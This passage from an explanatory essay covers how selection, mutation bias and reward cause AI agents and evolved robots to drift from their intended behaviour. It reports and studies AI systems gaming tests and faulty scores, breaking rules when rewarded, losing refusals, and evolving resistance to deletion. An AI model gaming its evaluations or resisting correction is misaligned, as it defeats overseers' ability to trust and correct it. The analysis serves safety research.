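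Boudry thinks that even then, a drive for self-preservation would take thousands or millions of generations to evolve. His own account of deception suggests that it might take far fewer. If language models can already imitate schemers because they learned from human writing, selection only has to favour the prompts or weights that bring out this behaviour. In the market experiment, the agents' behaviour changed greatly within 25 rounds.

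### Evidence that would favour each side

Part of the disagreement is about how to act before the evidence is conclusive. Müller and colleagues apply the precautionary principle and want regulation based on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that this ignores what is lost by giving up a useful technology, and cites opposition to nuclear power as an example. But he supports their proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents, even though he disagrees with them about how close the danger is.

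Boudry cites better scores on alignment tests as a sign that domestication is working, but scores would also rise if developers were selecting systems that were merely good at the tests. His case would be stronger if successive versions became both more capable and easier to correct in situations their developers had not trained or tested them on. The opposite trend would support Müller and colleagues, as would self-copying agents whose inherited differences helped them survive attempts at deletion.

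Hendrycks's argument depends on what customers reward. It would be stronger if companies that kept people in charge of important decisions steadily lost business to those that didn't, and if later systems inherited the winners' design. If companies instead lost customers whenever their systems misbehaved, the AI industry would be more like aviation. If a harmful trait spread through many systems that showed no sign of self-preservation, that would fit the title of Ramsey and Tao's paper better than Hendrycks's account.

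Researchers could look for selection directly in open-weight models. They could take many altered versions of one original model, measure how often each refuses dangerous requests, and count how many further versions people make from each. If the versions that refuse less leave more descendants, and the descendants inherit the difference, users are selecting against refusal or against something tied to it. If refusals decline equally in versions that nobody copies, the more likely cause is the fine-tuning itself, which would be a mutation bias.

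## What keeps an evolving system close to its purpose?

Reducing one cause of behavioural drift can make another worse. Breeding from 300 robots instead of 30 would slow the random replacement of left-leaders by right-leaders, but it would also create more chances for the final lunge to appear and be selected.

### Reducing the effects of chance

With five offspring per parent, genetic drift removes almost all of a population's initial diversity within 250 generations if there are 30 parents, but only about half if there are 300. Using 300 parents requires ten times as many tests per generation. A larger population doesn't slow the turnover of new neutral mutations or weaken a mutation bias.

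Scoring each agent several times makes it less likely that one becomes a parent by luck. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for the Khepera robot and based each score on only two trials. This let through "hit or miss" strategies, which did very well from some starting positions and very badly from others. A controller that works from half of all positions will succeed in two trials out of two a quarter of the time, but in ten out of ten only about once in 1,000. Ten trials take five times as long as two, and they average out luck only across the conditions the test includes.

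Saving earlier versions can protect traits that the score ignores, because a saved copy doesn't have to compete for its place. It also helps designers find when a trait was lost. Suppose a designer has saved 1,000 generations of the six-legged robot and finds that the latest one walks off ledges. Testing the middle generation shows which half contains the change, and repeating this on the remaining half finds the exact generation in about ten tests, provided the robots lost the ability to avoid ledges only once. But someone has to notice the loss first, and going back to an old version discards later improvements.

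### Measuring and balancing the mutation operator

A neutral control is most useful before the real run starts. The designer runs it for as many generations as the planned run and records every trait that matters. If the prompts get longer or the refusals rarer, the mutation operator has a bias that selection will have to overcome. Small biases take many runs to detect. In Pilgrim and colleagues' market experiment, the rise in accuracy was still uncertain after ten control runs, and a trend half that size would need about four times as many runs to stand out equally clearly. The bias may also change during the run, for example if a language model lengthens short prompts and shortens long ones.

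If two operators push a trait in opposite directions, mixing them can cancel the bias. Suppose one rewriting instruction adds ten words to a prompt on average and another removes five. Using the second twice as often as the first gives an average change of zero. The same mixture might still change the prompt's tone, and operators built on similar language models may share biases that no mixture removes. Gurkan and colleagues measured different wordings and models separately and found that operators differ. Their results do not show that a mixture would keep agents closer to their starting point.

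If its grid records smoothness, a diversity archive such as MAP-Elites keeps the best smooth gait available as a parent, even when the variation operator produces ten snapping gaits for every smooth one. But the archive can't store a gait that the operator never produces, and it preserves a dangerous gait just as it does a safe one.

### Repairing the score

When selection favours the wrong behaviour, the most direct remedy is to change the rule that decides which agents are copied, as Karl Sims did with his falling creatures. But when Peter Krcah made such a change to get rid of motionless towers, somersaults evolved instead, so a designer has to rerun the evolution after each change and check the result. In Eicher's simulation, adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs did harm on its own, but helped when the test as a whole also became more accurate.

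Held-out tests, which are not used to choose parents, show whether an improvement extends beyond the cases used for selection. The best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, did worse on the full Polyglot set than on the 50 tasks used in its search. But a held-out test can miss the same faults as the original test. If both test tracks are flat, neither will show that a robot ignores ledges.

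Watching an agent or reading its genome can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. Krcah's somersaults and the token market's terse prompts were both obvious to anyone who looked. But a genome is much harder to read when it is a list of network weights or the settings of a circuit like Thompson's, and watching is unlikely to catch a failure that happens once in 1,000 trials.

### Jakobi's noisy simulations

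Varying the test conditions can close loopholes that the designer hasn't found. Jakobi and colleagues evolved controllers in simulation and wanted them to work on a real robot. They did five runs at each of three levels of simulated noise for each of two tasks. They then transferred the controllers to a Khepera robot and gave marks out of 10 for how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

| Noise in the simulation | Avoiding obstacles | Seeking light |
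|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks were subjective and five runs is a small number, but individual failures help explain the pattern. In the simulation without noise, one robot circled the arena by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real Khepera never turned quite the same way twice, so it left this route and hit objects on the side where its network was blind.

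A controller from the noisiest simulation had the opposite problem. When it faced the light, both sensor readings were just too weak to drive it forward, so it relied on noise to push both high enough at once. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away from the light.

Evolution can exploit any noise that is always present, so adding more noise is not enough. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) proposes changing the simulation from one trial to the next. The designer first chooses the few real-world features that the robot needs, such as how its sensors respond to a wall. These features vary slightly between trials, to cover the likely errors in the simulation. Everything else varies so much that a controller can't score reliably by depending on it.

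In the first experiment, a Khepera robot drove up a T-shaped maze, passed a light on one side, and had to turn towards that side at the junction. In place of a junction, Jakobi's program took the robot out of a straight corridor, rotated it by 90 degrees and put it down in the middle of a second corridor. This left a solid wall behind the robot, where the real maze had an opening. To stop controllers from using that wall, the program made the sensor readings from it high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. It also varied the width and length of the corridors, the robot's starting angle and the speed of its wheels.

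Each score was an average over ten trials, and the algorithm tested both parents again whenever they produced an offspring. About 1,000 generations took four hours on a computer, compared with 17 months on a real robot. Jakobi then tested one of the evolved networks on the real Khepera, and it succeeded in all 60 trials. Twenty of these were in a corridor 11 cm wide, although the simulated corridors had never been narrower than 13 cm.

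In the second experiment, a larger robot with a camera had to approach a white triangle and avoid a white square while lamps flashed overhead. Controllers that other researchers had evolved directly on this robot succeeded about 80% of the time under suitable lighting, but failed completely when the lamps were on. Jakobi's simulation assumed only that the shapes always look brighter than the walls. Points on the walls had a brightness between 0 and 13, points on the shapes had 14 or 15, and the way brightness varied within those ranges changed between trials. The network evolved in this simulation succeeded in 195 of 200 real trials under the flashing lamps.

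This is strong evidence that the two networks had evolved not to rely on the artificial details of their simulations, although Jakobi did not evolve any networks under fixed conditions for comparison. The method's main limit is that too much variation can prevent anything useful from evolving. In the second experiment, the type of controller used in the earlier work failed repeatedly, and Jakobi had to replace it. The designer also has to recognise which details are artificial, and Jakobi warns that some are hard to spot.

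### Testing for lost abilities

None of this protects an ability that the trials never test. To protect such abilities, developers can use a regression suite, a fixed set of cases that an earlier version handled correctly. They run it on each new version and reject any version that fails. For a coding agent, the suite might contain 200 malicious requests that the original version refused.

Suppose a new version refuses all 200. If the cases are a random sample of the malicious requests it will receive, and its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^200. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

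p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 0.0149

So a perfect result still allows a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, or 150 failures in 10,000 malicious requests. Halving that limit would take a perfect result on about 400 cases. By the same calculation, Jakobi's 60 successes in the maze allow a failure rate of up to 4.9%.

Repeated selection on the same suite weakens even this assurance. A version that fails 2% of the time has a 1.76% chance of passing all 200 cases. If an algorithm tries 50 such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.0176)^50, or about 59%. To be 95% confident about whichever version passes, the developers would have to replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/50, which raises the limit to 3.4%.

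Even that figure assumes that the versions haven't adapted to the suite. In an evolving population, the versions that pass leave offspring, so mutations that fix only those 200 cases can build up. A perfect result then gives little evidence about other requests. The developers could restore the 1.5% limit by testing the final version once on 200 new cases.

A regression suite only detects that behaviour has been lost. Safe mutations reduce the damage each copy does, but only to behaviour on the recorded inputs. An extra instruction may restore only part of what an agent has lost, as it did for Shao and colleagues' coding agent.

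### Penalties for moving away

Another option is to lower the agent's score the further it moves from a reference model, usually the version before training. One such penalty, based on the size of the weight changes, barely reduced forgetting in the study of lost facts. The more common penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new model's probabilities for each answer differ from the reference model's.

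Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, give the formula for the simplest case, in which an agent either completes a task by breaking a rule or follows the rule. If breaking the rule earns Δ more reward and β is the weight of the penalty, the best policy under this score satisfies:

new odds of breaking the rule = reference odds × e^(Δ/β)

Suppose the reference model breaks the rule 1% of the time (odds of 1 to 99) and Δ is 1. With β at 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4 and the agent breaks the rule about 7% of the time. With β at 0.2, the odds rise by a factor of 148 and the agent breaks the rule 60% of the time. A large enough reward can overcome any fixed penalty. A heavier penalty keeps the agent closer to the reference model, but it also preserves the model's faults and leaves less room for improvement.

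In Qiu and colleagues' experiment with short answers, a penalty of this kind closed the loophole that models trained with GRPO had exploited. Brennan and colleagues propose testing whether such a penalty can also preserve good conduct when later training rewards only finished tasks, but they haven't run that experiment.

### A model of learned conduct

*Alignment by Socialization* centres on a mathematical model of an environment that sometimes rewards finishing a task and sometimes rewards following a rule instead. The model makes strong assumptions. In each generation, every copy of an agent faces the same situation and chooses either to finish the task or to follow the rule. The environment then rewards the same action for every copy. Copies that chose it all leave the same number of offspring, and the others leave none. The population is infinitely large, and the reward in one generation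 doesn't affect the reward in the next.

Suppose the environment rewards doing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%, and each successful copy leaves two offspring. If every copy does the task, the population doubles each generation until the rule is rewarded, then dies out. If 80% do the task and 20% follow the rule, the population multiplies by 1.6 when the task is rewarded and by 0.4 when the rule is. Its long-run growth factor is 1.6^0.8 × 0.4^0.2 = 1.21, or 21% per generation, and no other split grows faster. If people never reward breaking the rule, the best share of rule-breakers is zero.

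An agent can learn the right split by keeping two tallies for each situation, one for each action that earned a reward. If both tallies start at 1 and only following the rule earns a reward for 100 generations, the agent will break the rule with probability 1/102. Now suppose developers train it further in a setting that rewards only finished tasks. After n rounds, the probability is:

(1 + n)/(102 + n)

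After 100 generations of earlier experience, a copy's chance of breaking the rule takes 100 rounds to reach one half. But if an inspector checks one copy per round, the first violation will probably appear within 12 rounds. With 1,000 generations of experience, these figures become 1,000 and 37, so longer experience delays the first violation much less than it delays the rise to one half. Running many copies brings the first violation forward. With 100 copies and 100 generations of experience, the chance that at least one copy breaks the rule in the first round is about 63%.

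The protection depends on memory. An agent that moves a tenth of the way towards each new result reaches one half within seven rounds, however long it followed the rule before. Brennan and colleagues found a similar difference in small neural networks trained to predict which action would earn a reward. A network that kept training on its whole history broke the rule 12% of the time after about 21 rounds per situation. Networks that trained only on the newest result broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four. This supports mixing old data into new training, but the networks took only two or three numbers as input, so the result may not carry over to language models.

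In the model, a built-in prohibition avoids the problem because later training can't change it. However, if people want the forbidden action in 5% of generations, the population dies out after 20 generations on average. The model also assumes that the environment measures conduct correctly, so it leaves out agents that exploit a faulty score, as happened in most of the documented cases.

### Rules that agents enforce on each other

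In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks whether a population could keep serving people if nobody controlled which agents reproduced. In his model, barley farms and hops farms trade to make beer. Each farm then divides its beer between people and its own expansion, and the farms that invest most in expansion tend to take over vacant ones. Serving people therefore always reduces a farm's number of offspring. Each farm has a constitution, a short list of written principles that it passes on to the farms it acquires.

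Farms could protect sharing by refusing to trade with farms that don't share. But as long as every farm shares, one that drops this rule loses nothing. Farms without the rule can therefore become common, and selfish farms can then trade with them. Chassang proposes a rule that refers to itself, so that a farm also rejects partners that don't have the same rule. In a very large population, this keeps out any rare mutant.

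It doesn't work for long in a finite population that keeps mutating. Suppose that enforcers give half their beer to people and trade only with one another, so that selfish farms can trade only among themselves. If selfish farms make up a share u of the population, an enforcer invests 0.5 × (1 − u) on average and a selfish farm invests u. Enforcers grow faster only while u is below one-third. When mutations are rare, the share of time that a population of N farms spends with enforcers in control is:

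0.5^(N−1) / (1 + 0.5^(N−1))

This is a third of the time for two farms and 0.2% of the time for ten. A larger population makes takeovers rarer in both directions, but it reduces takeovers by enforcers much more. Increasing the population, the usual remedy for genetic drift, therefore makes the long-run outcome worse here.

Chassang proposes a "pragmatic" enforcer as an improvement. It shares, and rejects partners, only when its own type has a large enough majority, and otherwise behaves selfishly. In a model with just these two types and suitable thresholds, pragmatic enforcers control the population at least half the time.

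He also tested four constitutions on language-model agents. He ran ten simulations per constitution, each with 100 farms and 100 rounds, and 40 farms changed hands in each round. The pragmatic constitution was milder than the theoretical version because its farms still gave people 30% of their beer when a partner did not share.

| Starting constitution | Successful trades (%) | Beer given to people (%) | Beer given to people (units) |
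|---|---|---|---|
| Share with people | 99.1 | 13.9 | 2,371 |
| Also reject partners that don't share | 91.8 | 21.6 | 3,412 |
| Also reject partners without such rules | 76.3 | 26.7 | 3,472 |
| Pragmatic version | 76.5 | 33.0 | 4,334 |

The self-referring rule raised the percentage of beer that went to people but hardly changed the amount, because it also blocked many trades. The pragmatic version did better on both measures. Sharing still declined under all four constitutions, and under the first three it averaged only about 6% in the last 20 rounds.

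Both the theory and the simulation assume that agents can read one another's constitutions and that no agent can produce anything valuable alone. Chassang acknowledges that it may be hard to check whether a real AI system follows its constitution, and that the approach would fail if a few agents controlled production.

The simulation also mixes selection with mutation bias. In each round, the language model had a one-in-four chance of replacing one of each farm's ten possible principles, so any particular principle had a 2.5% chance of being replaced. Even if farms had changed hands at random, only about 8% of lineages (0.975^100) would have kept their original sharing rule for 100 rounds. The differences between constitutions suggest that the trading rules slowed the decline, but none of the four treatments assigned vacant farms at random, so the results don't show how much of the decline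 came from selection.
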